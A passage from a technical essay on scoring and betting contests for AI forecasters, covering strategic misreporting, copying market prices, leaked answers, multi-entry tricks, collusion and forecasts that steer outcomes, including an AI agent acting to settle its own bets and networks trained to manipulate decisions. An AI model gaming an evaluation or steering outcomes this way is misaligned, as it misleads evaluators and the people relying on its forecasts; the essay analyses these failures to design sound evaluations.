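A search in December 2026 found no long pairwise contest among the best AI forecasters that used anytime-valid tests. The statistical methods are available, but they are very new and were designed for other uses. Khosravi and Huo designed theirs for general leaderboards of language models. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) also covers such leaderboards and deals with models whose answers and scores vary from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues list a market with only AI traders as future work.

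Such a contest wouldn't need a new exchange, because an evaluator could compute the bets from existing forecasts. Prophet Arena's records would suit this well, because every model answered the same questions with the same information. The 1,367 events contain 72,136 markets, but many depend on each other, such as those on which team will win a championship. The evaluator would have to treat each event as one question, and choose the pairs and the betting rules before looking at who had won.

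## How a forecaster can win without being better

The contests described so far judge forecasters by the probabilities they state. A forecaster can sometimes improve its result by stating something other than its real estimate, by copying someone else's, or by finding the answer instead of predicting it. An AI system can come to do these things without intending to if its developers train it on contest results or enter whichever version ranked highest last time, since both tend to produce whatever behaviour the contest rewards.

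### Shading a forecast

Suppose Bob and Alice again have $50 each. Alice says the home team has a 50% chance, and Bob really believes 80%. Bob's best report depends on what he wants to maximise:

| Bob's goal | Best report |
|---|---|
| Expected log of his wealth relative to Alice's | 80% |
| Expected log of his share of the pot | 72% |
| Expected share of the pot | 83% |
| Chance of finishing ahead of Alice on this question | anything above 50% |

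If Bob reports r, the first goal depends on r only through 0.8 ln r + 0.2 ln(1 − r). This is his expected log score, so honesty is best. For the second goal he maximises

0.8 ln(r/(r + 0.5)) + 0.2 ln((1 − r)/(1.5 − r)).

The derivative is zero when 3r² − 10.5r + 6 = 0, which gives r = 0.719. The two answers differ because Bob's report moves the price. If he reports 72% instead of 80%, he buys fewer shares but pays 61 cents for each instead of 65. The price cancels out of the ratio of his wealth to Alice's, but not out of his share of the total wealth.

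Shading is worth about 1.2% per question to Bob, and less if he has a smaller share of the market. If he has a tenth of the money and everyone else reports 50%, his best report for the second goal is 78%. An evaluator can remove the motive to shade by ranking forecasters on wealth ratios or total log scores instead of final balances.

Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, find the same weakness in a betting pool where everyone stakes a fixed budget at a common price. Suppose three people with $1 each think an event has a 40%, 66.7% and 80% chance of happening. The price settles at 66.7 cents, so the middle bettor expects no profit. If she instead reports 60%, the price falls to 60 cents, and she expects to make about 5.6 cents in total by buying shares she values at 66.7 cents each. Freeman and Pennock prove that opportunities to profit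 from misreporting fade as the number of bettors grows, and such opportunities were rare in simulations that used real forecasts from an online contest. But a bet between two AI systems has the fewest bettors possible, and the effect is largest there.

Weighted-score wagering, which Lambert, Langford and colleagues proposed in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, does away with the price. Each participant's profit is

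wager × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by their wagers),

where the score can be one minus the Brier score. If Bob and Alice wager $50 each, Bob wins $5.25 after a home win and loses $9.75 after a home loss. He can't change Alice's score, so he maximises his expected profit by making his own expected score as good as possible, which means reporting 80%. Nobody can lose more than they wagered, and the organiser neither gains nor loses. Participants also gain nothing by splitting a wager among several identities. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, prove that the Brier version is essentially the only smooth rule that has these properties and always pays more, on average, for forecasts closer to the truth.

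With two equal wagers, this rule multiplies Bob's money by one plus half the difference in Brier scores. Khosravi and Huo's boldest bettor gets the same factor, so their ranking method already uses bets that reward honesty. The disadvantage is that the bets are small, so a home win leaves Bob with 1.23 times Alice's money instead of 1.6 times. Some loss of this sort is unavoidable. Freeman and Pennock cite a theorem that no betting rule can at once make honesty optimal, protect honest bettors from expected losses, cost the organiser nothing, and arrange every bet that the participants would accept.

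Weighted-score wagering also lets someone who can see the other forecasts make a riskless profit whenever those forecasts differ, as Luo and colleagues point out. If two rivals say 30% and 70%, and all three participants wager $1, a third who says 50% gains 2.7 cents whatever happens. Sealing the forecasts until everyone has submitted prevents this. One version of Luo and colleagues' own rule removes the riskless profit by using the score of the others' average forecast as the baseline, but it may cost the organiser a limited amount.

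The other weakness arises when forecasters would change their minds on seeing each other's forecasts. Lambert and colleagues find that honesty is then only approximately optimal, because the total amount wagered may carry information about the outcome. The organiser can avoid this problem by fixing all the wagers in advance.

### Playing for first place

None of these rules makes a forecaster report honestly if it only wants to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it considers 80% likely. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic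 Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on a single fair coin toss in which the forecasters report 50%, 90% and 10%. The forecaster who reports 50% is exactly right but can't win, because one of the other two will always be closer to the outcome.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

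Longer contests don't solve the problem if many questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hidden coin toss that gives all the events in a contest the same chance, either two-thirds or one-third. Before the toss, the correct forecast for each event is 50%. In a 100-question contest, a gambler who always says two-thirds will typically finish about 290 times as rich as the calibrated forecaster, who says 50%, if the guess is right, and nearly bankrupt if it is wrong. Overall, the gambler finishes ahead about 48% of the time. If another gambler makes the opposite guess, one of the two beats the calibrated forecaster about 96% of the time. An election could have the same effect as the coin toss in a contest about next year's politics. *Pitfalls* notes that it is unclear whether current language models bet like this, since their answers to related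 questions are often inconsistent. But a leaderboard with hundreds of entries will favour systems whose overconfidence happened to match events.

The best protection is to carry wealth across several periods with different hidden causes. Over two periods, the gambler's chance of being ahead of the calibrated forecaster drops to about 25%, because a wrong guess loses roughly three times as much log wealth as a right guess gains. In tests on past questions, the organiser has to change the forecasting date as well as the questions, or the same election will decide the questions in both periods.

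Witkowski and colleagues change the prize instead. They prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports. They therefore use a lottery, in which each of n entrants wins with a probability of

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

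The score must lie between 0 and 1. If the score is one minus the Brier score, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects a 50.5% chance of beating the rival at 90% if they report 80%, and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%. When there are many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is then optimal for forecasters who regard the questions as unrelated.

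However, the lotteries add a lot of luck. Frongillo and colleagues consider a contest with 100 entrants, where one forecasts perfectly and the other 99 are always completely wrong. The perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under a 1% chance. By the bounds in their paper, it would take up to about 440,000 questions with lotteries to be 95% sure of picking someone within 0.1 Brier points of the best of 100 entrants. If everyone forecast honestly, picking the entrant with the highest total score would take about 1,500. Landgraf's contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions.

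Frongillo and colleagues recover most of this loss by accepting nearly honest reports. Their rule draws one winner at the end, with chances that change smoothly with total scores, so a single exaggerated report has little effect on who wins. Forecasters never gain by reporting something far from their beliefs, and the number of questions needed grows about as slowly as it does with honest forecasters. This seems the more practical choice for a contest that must have a winner. An evaluator only comparing systems can avoid the problem by publishing score differences without a prize, although developers may still treat first place as a prize.

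### Copying the price

A forecaster who repeats the market price neither wins nor loses when betting at that price, and one who repeats a rival's forecasts ties with that rival. If most entrants are worse than the market, a forecaster with no skill can get a respectable rank by copying it.

ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each of its market questions. In August 2026, Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on these questions to examine what their scores measure, and worked out the score for handing the price back unchanged. ForecastBench's index for such a copier is

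(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.93.

The first number under the root is the market's average squared error on the day forecasts were due. The second is the additional error of the price entrants saw, which was ten days older. Dominus calls the result the copier line. Cassi's system was 5.67 points above it and the superforecasters 4.67, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below it.

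Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested against the market, 442 were significantly worse than it, even after a correction for the number of tests. This slightly overstates how badly the entries did, because the test used the price on the due date, which nobody had when forecasting. Still, the entries were clearly worse than the market in general. When ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions, they score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by repeating the price.

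One of the top thirty entries forecast within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Dominus cautions that such a resemblance doesn't prove copying. Half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where a good independent forecast would often be close to the market price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

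An organiser can enter the market price as a contestant and measure how much each forecaster wins from it. *Pitfalls* recommends measuring this advantage over the crowd, and even giving every model the price. A forecaster who copies the price then wins nothing, but still ranks above an independent forecaster who is slightly worse than the market and who may be more useful on questions that have no market. The evaluator needs questions without prices to find out. The copier line also moves as the mix of questions changes. The version based on the due-date price fell from 76.31 in April to 72.26 in August, so a score means little unless compared with the line on the same date.

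### Finding the answer instead of predicting it

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways in which the answer can leak when developers test forecasters on past questions.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Questions that a program writes from news articles have a related fault, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. After training on similar questions, a small language model from 2021 with no access to news correctly answered over 80% of one set of such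 yes-or-no questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Leaked answers to a few questions can decide a bet. If a forecaster exploits leaks on 3.8% of questions, giving the right answer 99% where its rival gives it 50%, and the two agree on everything else, its log wealth relative to the rival grows by 0.026 per question. That is about five times the growth rate it would get by correctly saying 50% against a rival who is off by 5 percentage points. Its wealth would reach 20 times the rival's after about 115 questions. Ville's inequality doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that nobody knows the outcome when betting.

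Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently shows the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Some pages have an old date but contain newer text. A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than documented, it gave the date of a summit in that month, although it might have guessed the date from earlier reports.

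Live contests avoid these leaks. To limit them in tests on past events, *Pitfalls* suggests using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test. The model should search an archive of reliably dated pages, and the questions should concern events after its release, not just after its stated cutoff. Filters can remove pages that obviously reveal the answer, but they can't undo search rankings that reflect later events.

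Models can use human forecasts even in a live contest. In May 2023, people began betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasoning on a public web page. A model that reads such a page can match the human forecasters without forecasting independently. Two models can also perform differently because only one of them found the page.

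### Ruin and wrongly recorded outcomes

With Kelly stakes, one forecast near zero can wipe out a forecaster's gains from many earlier questions. That loss is fair if the forecaster was wrong, but sometimes the question was resolved incorrectly. *Pitfalls* cites an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool, and notes that the exchange Polymarket has settled some markets mistakenly or controversially.

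Suppose A gives 99.9% and B gives 95% to a series of events that all happen. A gains about 5% on B each time the organiser records the outcome correctly. When the organiser wrongly records that an event didn't happen, A's wealth relative to B's falls to a fiftieth of what it was. A then needs 78 correctly recorded events to recover, but at an error rate of 2%, one event in 50 is recorded wrongly on average, so A loses to B in the long run despite being the better forecaster.

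If the organiser limits forecasts to between 1% and 99%, A wins again, though slowly. *Pitfalls* calculates the best limit for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities when these are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the error rate is η, the forecaster gets the best average log score by never going below

2η/(1 + 2η),

or above one minus that number. For an error rate of 2%, the limits are 3.8% and 96.2%. The improvement is only about 0.0008 per question, because extreme probabilities are uncommon in that example. It would probably be larger in a contest full of near-certain events.

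The forecaster can do better still by predicting the record instead of the event. If the organiser records 2% of outcomes wrongly, an event with a 99.9% chance of happening has a 97.9% chance of being recorded as happening, so reporting 97.9% gives the best expected log score. The log score still rewards an honest forecast, but of what the organiser will record rather than of what will happen.

Limits also hide differences in skill. An organiser who treats every probability below 1% as 1% can't tell a forecaster who knows that a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance from one who thinks it is 1 in 100. Staking half the Kelly amount is a milder restriction. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount on the average of the forecast and the market price, so a forecaster can't lose more than half their wealth on any one question.

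The Brier score prevents ruin without any added limits, because one question can add at most 1 to a forecaster's total. In the example with 2% errors, A averages 0.0200 and B averages 0.0205, so A stays ahead. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a single-prize contest cannot both make honesty strictly optimal and always favour the forecaster with the better expected log score, because the log score has no lower limit. An organiser who wants both properties has to use a bounded score.

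### Several entries from one developer

A developer can raise one system's balance by entering many copies of a model and having most of them lose on purpose, but this doesn't change who is ahead. Suppose ten of the developer's systems and one rival start with $1 each, and the true chance of every event is 50%. The rival and one of the developer's systems forecast 50%, while the other nine forecast 90%. The rival and the developer's accurate system will each eventually approach $5.50. Neither gets ahead, because the ratio between two forecasters' balances doesn't depend on anyone else's forecasts.

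This protection fails if forecasters meet in separate matches and can give a different forecast in each. A copy could then deliberately lose to the favourite and try to win against everyone else. Organisers can prevent this by taking one sealed forecast per question from each entrant and using it against all opponents.

A developer can also guarantee that one copy does well by having each copy bet on different results. Suppose B's probabilities are correct, and the possible results of a contest fall into twenty equally likely groups. The developer enters twenty systems, each of which stakes everything on a different group. One of them is certain to finish with 20 times its starting money at B's odds, although each system has only a 5% chance of doing so, the most that Ville's inequality allows. The usual correction for twenty entries raises the threshold to 400 times the starting money, which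 none of them can reach.

Worthless copies can also protect a favourite from elimination. Arnold and colleagues' method eliminates a candidate when the average of its rivals' winning bets is high enough, so adding nine worthless rivals to one strong one cuts that average to a tenth. An organiser can prevent this by giving equal weight and equal starting money to each developer rather than each entry. The lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues need a similar rule, since every extra entry gives a developer another chance at the prize. Developers can get round such rules by registering under several names, and two developers who build on the same underlying model may make the same errors without colluding.

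Entrants can also agree on a false probability. Suppose a group with 90% of the money says 20% for events whose true chance is 40%, and an honest outsider with the other 10% says 40%. The price starts at 22%, and the group's members lose nothing to each other. The outsider needs about 21 such questions, on average, to become richer than the whole group. The error is therefore corrected fairly quickly, but only if there is an honest outsider and the questions resolve.

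### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of inflation affect how people spend, and forecasts of crime affect where police go. A forecaster scored on accuracy may therefore benefit from making the world easier to predict. Hudson (2024) studies this problem in *Joint Scoring Rules*, for cases where someone asks for forecasts to choose between actions.

In one example, the first action has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. The decision-maker picks the action with the higher forecast, and the forecaster gets a log score on that action. An honest forecaster gets the first action chosen and expects a score of −0.69. A forecaster who lies only about the first action, giving it a 20% chance, gets the second chosen and expects −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is less uncertain than one with a 50% chance. Othman and Sandholm had already proved that, with a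 single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker finds the best action.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. A bet between two forecasters works this way, since the log of their wealth ratio is the difference between their log scores. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision towards a predictable action, because that improves its rival's score as much as its own.

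The decision-maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they believe the most favourable forecast for each action and choose the action that looks best as a result. If one forecaster says 20% for the first action and the other honestly says 50%, the first action is still chosen, and the forecaster who said 20% expects to lose 0.22 to its rival. A forecaster who exaggerates by claiming that the second action has a 90% chance gets it chosen, but expects to lose 1.19 to a rival who says 25%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a situation where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report) the best action is chosen and all forecasts for it are honest. Among rules that treat outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind have this property.

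The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, aim only to maximize their scores, and take the others' reports as given. The last assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, which might reason alike and misreport in the same way. Each would then score zero, the same as if all had been honest, and the misreporting would continue unless one copy deviated.

Forecasts for rejected actions may also be inaccurate, since nobody observes what those actions would have done. A decision-maker who wants accurate forecasts for them can choose at random among the actions they would be willing to take. The list of actions must be detailed, because if someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal could still steer them to a cheap dish. The decision-maker can search a long list by halving it repeatedly, which takes about ten comparisons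 for 1,000 options.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing which action was chosen. With ordinary scores, they steered decisions towards predictable results. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering that networks had already learned, and the version that compared two different predictions from the same network did so faster than removing the reward for influence. This is encouraging evidence for the training method, but the networks were far simpler than a modern forecasting system and all had the same information.

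Zero-sum scores don't help when a forecast changes the outcome directly. If a well-known forecaster publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail, depositors may panic. If that causes the bank to fail, the forecaster takes money from a rival who judged the bank's finances correctly. Organisers can keep forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, but nobody can use them in the meantime. Organisers also have to leave out questions that an entrant can settle itself. The play-money exchange Manifold has hosted questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?", which the person asking can bet on and then decide. An AI agent that can trade, post online or send messages could do the same on a much wider range of questions, and betting gives it a reason to do so.

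## Questions that resolve late or never

Bets like those on colds in 2040 or on the economic effects of an election settle years later or not at all. Evaluators who can't wait have to settle them with a substitute for the outcome, such as questions that resolve sooner, contradictions among a forecaster's own answers, or the reports of other forecasters. A forecaster can win on any of these substitutes without being better at forecasting the event in question.

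### Short questions as a proxy for long ones

The simplest substitute is to have the forecasters bet on questions that resolve within weeks or months and assume that the winner is also better at distant ones. The e-process guarantee holds in full only for the short-term questions, and the bets can't test that assumption.

How much that assumption matters depends on how closely the two skills go together. Suppose both skills follow a normal distribution across forecasters, with a correlation r between them. If an evaluator knows only that A is better than B at short questions, the chance that A is also better at long ones is

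1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

That is 50% if r is 0, 67% if r is 0.5 and 86% if r is 0.9. More short questions make it more certain that A is better at short questions, but they can't raise the chance above these figures.

There is little evidence about r. The best comes from a tournament that began in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 questions that have resolved. The correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

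This result compares short-run accuracy with opinions about the long run, because nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet, so it doesn't show that short-run skill fails to carry over. Agreement about 2100 among the most accurate forecasters would have been a reason to trust their view, but they didn't agree. Luck also explains much of the difference in accuracy between individuals after only 38 questions, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship between accuracy and long-run views. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

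The tournament gives a more specific reason for caution: forecasters who expect little to happen do well on short-term questions, but that may be the wrong habit for questions about 2100. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. Superforecasters and subject experts both did badly on AI progress, which was fast. On average, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks and experts gave 24.6%, although the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, still underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics,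 and it solved one by November.

Interim data can partly answer some long questions before they resolve. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a post by a hobbyist who builds forecasting bots, gives the example of a bot that predicts on 1 September that there will be 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If there are 10,000 in September alone, the forecast was almost certainly too low. This works for running totals and prices, but someone has to choose a suitable interim figure for each question. To keep the e-process guarantee, forecasters would also have to state probabilities for that figure in advance, so predicting it becomes another short question.

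Conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins, raise a similar doubt. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions but expect it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

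If a question's condition fails, the stakes are returned. This multiplies wealth by exactly 1, so the record remains an e-process, but it covers only questions whose conditions came true. If no government ever tries a policy, bets on its effects will never settle. For questions about cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused. Bets on such games would have real outcomes, but the evaluator would still have to assume that skill in the game carries over to the real world.

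### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. An opponent who can trade at those prices sells the forecaster one share in each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents. Exactly one share will pay $1, so the opponent collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an opponent can construct one exactly when the forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution fits them all. The opponent doesn't need to know anything about the event, and nobody has to wait for the outcome.

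Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking for contradictions in a system's answers when people can't judge whether they are correct. Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but on 200,000 such boards the engine's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the engine's recommended move. Searching eight times as deeply reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse from one year to the next.

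Each contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the system may still be strong. The chess engine Leela makes these mistakes and still beats human players.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into a measure of forecasting ability. They defined ten checks and measured each violation by the log wealth that a rival could be certain of gaining. In the 60% and 50% example, the rival's best forecasts are 55.05% for the event and 44.95% for its negation. The rival's wealth relative to the forecaster's then changes by

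(0.5505/0.6) × (0.5505/0.5) = 1.010 if the event happens, and
(0.4495/0.4) × (0.4495/0.5) = 1.010 if it doesn't.

The rival gains about 1% either way, or 0.01 in log wealth, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they let a rival gain 0.057 in log wealth.

They applied the checks to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions from forecasting platforms and questions a program wrote from news articles. They could compare each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score because all the questions had resolved. A positive correlation means that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

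| Check | What it requires | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | the same probability for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
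| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the most informative of these, while negation, the simplest, correlated in the wrong direction on news questions. Paleka and colleagues also found that error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the relationship in the combined figures may exist simply because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of contradiction, based on how far a set of forecasts departs from random sampling error, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

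They also tried correcting a forecaster's probabilities to remove contradictions. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. The rival in the example is certain to beat the original forecaster only when both questions are scored together. On the first question alone, moving from 60% to 55.05% makes the score worse if the event happens.

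Newer models still produce contradictory forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news, using ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. On pairs of opposite questions, the average squared error was 0.047, meaning the two probabilities typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 percentage points. They then trained a small model to revise the probabilities for a group of related questions together, using the forecaster's reasoning. This reduced the squared error by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the small model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Two other methods removed every contradiction, but adjusting the probabilities to a nearby consistent set improved the score by only 2.8%, and using an untrained language model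 made it 4% worse. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from reconsidering the evidence, with consistency as a by-product.

Training for accuracy may produce consistency more readily than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a model trained on the outcomes of forecasts also became harder to exploit for a guaranteed profit, although the training didn't aim at that.

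Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a share. For each of 100 cases, the models gave probabilities for 14 overlapping ranges of returns, with a separate session for each range. They then calculated the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per $1 of stakes, which is 5 cents in the 60% and 50% example. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

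This approach needs far less data than betting on outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their coherence and only 32 by their Brier scores, because luck in the outcomes doesn't affect coherence. But a rank correlation of 0.91 typically still leaves about one pair in eight in the opposite order. Coherence also depends heavily on the prompt, and irrelevant details in it could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

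Consistency checks are also less informative when the model sees related questions together. Yang and colleagues found that most models in Prophet Arena did very well on two simple consistency measures, probably because a model that sees all of an event's possible results can make its answers add up. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a product that forecasts both branches of a conditional question jointly so that they stay coherent. This is useful to customers, but it means an evaluator learns little from checking the two branches against each other.

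The main gap in this method is that a coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Suppose the true chance of an event is 55%. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that it happens and a 50% chance that it doesn't is off by five points on each question. One who says 90% and 10% is off by 35 points on each, but nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. Training a model to pass such checks may therefore make it consistent without making it more accurate.

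A guaranteed profit proves that at least one of a forecaster's probabilities is wrong, with no risk of error, whereas an e-process leaves some risk. But unlike an e-process, it can't test whether A forecasts better than B. An evaluator could apply the ranking methods described earlier to coherence scores and keep their guarantees, but this would rank forecasters by coherence rather than accuracy. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

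### Markets settled by the last report

In Beuoy's basketball example, Bob lost $9.45 before the game ended because he kept moving to views Alice already held. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed a market in which payments depend entirely on what later forecasters report (*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, 2023).

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a probability. After every report the market closes with a fixed probability α, so nobody knows who will be last. The final report r then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the previous report from p to q receives

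r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If r were 1 or 0, this would be the difference between the two log scores, as in an ordinary bet. If the previous report was 50% and Bob says 80%, he gains 0.12 if the market closes at 75% and loses 0.22 if it closes at 50%. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead. An organiser who wants T + k forecasters on average sets α to 1/(T + k).

The final forecaster is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because they have seen everyone else's reports and have some information of their own. If Bob believes 80% and says so, later information may move the market up or down, but he should expect it to close at 80% on average. Under the payment formula, he earns the most on average by reporting the value he expects r to have, so he should report 80%.

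Bob may be able to profit from misreporting, because his report can also influence r. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50%, and the first forecaster's private information leads them to believe either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first forecaster believes 49% and reports it, the market barely moves and they are paid close to zero. If they report 99% instead, the second forecaster believes them, the market closes at about 99%, and the first forecaster is paid about 0.64.

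The flat fee for the last k forecasters solves this problem, because anyone whose pay depends on r has at least k later forecasters between them and the end. If each of these has independent information, they dilute the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the difference between Bob's belief and the final report he expects is at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where η is the lowest probability of any piece of private information, and 1 − δ measures how similar the information looks whether or not the event will happen. If everyone receives a yes-or-no hint that is right 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 0.917, so 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the difference below one percentage point. If the hints are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough.

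With enough later forecasters, honesty is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A forecaster at any point in the sequence who expects everyone else to be honest and to trust the reports they see will earn less on average by misreporting. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, reasons perfectly, cares only about expected payment, and has information that is independent of everyone else's once the outcome is fixed. This result about incentives does not limit how far the final report can be from the truth.

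Someone who cares about the answer could manipulate the closing report. A random ending makes this harder but not impossible. If 5 of 50 forecasters try to push the answer the same way and the order is random, one of them will be last about 10% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports to make payments less variable, which would also reduce the influence of any one manipulator.

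Another objection is that honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone expects everyone else to say 50%, saying 50% is the best response. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that nobody after the first forecaster then earns anything, so honesty pays better. Forecasters could also agree to swap the meanings of yes and no. A variant that scores each forecaster against someone a fixed number of places later is worse, because forecasters can earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0 and 100%. Scoring everyone against the final report prevents this.

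The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a market a bubble with no fundamental value if nothing outside it settles the bets. One reply, argued in *Self-resolving information markets* (2018), is that traders who have to guess what the others will say need something that is salient to all of them. In experiments reported in *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that prices in markets without outside settlement tracked those in otherwise identical markets with real outcomes significantly more closely than chance would explain. This is encouraging, but those markets didn't use the rules of Srinivasan and colleagues, whose paper contains no experiments and names testing as the most important next step.

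The most serious problem for AI forecasters is shared error. Systems that learned from similar data and read the same news don't have independent information, so 45 copies of one model would do little to offset a dishonest forecast or correct a mistake. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%. One system forecasts 10%, while the others all forecast 30% and don't adjust to it. The accurate system would gain 0.12 per question on average if real outcomes settled the bets, but it loses 0.15 when the others' 30% forecast settles them.

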